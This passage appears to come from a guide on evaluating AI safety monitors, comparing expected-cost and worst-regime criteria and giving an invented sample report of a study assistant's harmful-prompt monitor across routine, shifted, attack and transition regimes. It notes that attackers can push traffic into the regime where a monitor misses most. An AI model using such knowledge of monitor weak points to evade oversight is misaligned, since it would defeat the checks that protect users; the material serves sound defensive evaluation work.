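where *t* is its recall. Suppose one item in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of them. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the monitor is worth running at any false-alarm rate up to 9%. If a miss costs only ten times as much, the limit is 0.09%.

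*RESCUE* (2026) made a fuller calculation for monitors that stop a robot when it seems to be failing, including how late each alarm came. In one set of tests, a monitor caught 87.9% of failures, but the robot would have done better without it, according to this calculation. The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, and it needed to be no more than 1.01% for the monitor to be worth using. The threshold was meant to give a rate of 5%, which would also have been too high.

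Expected cost is hard to use because it requires estimates of the harm and of how often each regime will occur. Nobody can estimate the harm from a successful biological attack precisely, and attackers can shift more traffic into the regime where the monitor performs worst. The worst-regime criterion needs neither estimate, and it can reveal a failure that an average hides. *ConfGuard* (2026) tested a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance. It set the monitor's thresholds during smooth operation, then applied them while operating conditions kept switching. The monitor wrongly rejected 4.0% of normal data on average, within its 5% target, but 6.1% in the worst repetition.

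The worst miss rate observed across many small samples tends to overstate the true worst rate, because it partly reflects bad luck. If a monitor has a true miss rate of 10% in each of 20 regimes, and the evaluator tests 50 independent harmful items in each, there is about a 70% chance that at least one regime will show a miss rate of 18% or more. A developer should therefore retest the worst regime on new items before redesigning the monitor around it. The worst-case criterion also needs a limit on false alarms, because a monitor could otherwise reach a miss rate of zero by flagging everything.

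Performance in the worst regime is usually the better measure for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who finds that regime will keep using it. Expected loss makes more sense for ordinary changes in traffic, where the developer has some idea how often they happen and nobody is trying to exploit the monitor's weak points.

### A sample report

Every number in this example is invented. It describes a monitor for a study assistant that receives 100,000 prompts a day.

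| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Regimes | Fixed on 1 March, before scoring |
| Routine | Any day not listed below |
| Shifted | 45 days of exam season, when students send more long documents |
| Attack | Days when a red team replays a campaign of 1,000 harmful requests |
| Transition | The first three days after each of six model releases, before retuning |
| Priority if two apply | Attack, then transition, then shifted |
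| Flag | A score above 0.62, which refers the prompt to a person; errors count as unflagged |
| Threshold | Set on January's routine traffic and frozen |
| Attackers | Eight paid testers, 400 hours in total, told after each attempt whether the monitor had flagged it |
| Correlation within a campaign | 0.5, estimated from last year's campaigns |
| Review capacity | 40 hours a day at five minutes a flag, or 480 flags |

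The intervals in the results are 95% Wilson intervals based on the effective number of harmful items. The expected flags are calculated on the assumption of ten harmful prompts a day outside the attack regime.

| Result | Routine | Shifted | Attack | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items tested | 400 | 300 | 500 | 40 |
| Separate campaigns or sources | 200 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Effective number of harmful items | 267 | 100 | 91 | 27 |
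| Harmful items missed | 20 | 45 | 150 | 10 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 15% | 30% | 25% |
| 95% interval for the miss rate | 3–8% | 9–23% | 22–40% | 12–44% |
| False alarms / harmless items | 100 / 100,000 | 60 / 20,000 | 10 / 10,000 | 120 / 20,000 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Coverage in production | 99.5% | 97% | Not measured | 92% |
| Changes detected in ten replays | No change to detect | 8 | 9 | 10 |
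| Median delay when detected | Not applicable | 6 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Expected flags a day | 110 | 300 | 800 | 560 |
| Share of flags reviewed | 100% | 100% | 60% | 86% |
| Harmful items that reach a reviewer | 95% | 82% | 42%, if coverage is complete | 59% |

The last row is the product of coverage, recall and the share of flags reviewed, assuming that reviewers open flags at random when they can't open them all. During transitions the monitor catches 75% of the harmful items it scores, but 59% of all harmful items reach a person, because some are never scored and the queue is too long for reviewers to open every flag. Faster review alone could raise this to at most 69%.

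The average miss rate for a year with two attack days is 15%. This average weights each regime by its expected share of harmful items, which is 53% for routine, 8% for shifted, 36% for attack and 3% for transition. With ten attack days and eight fewer routine days, the average would be 24%.
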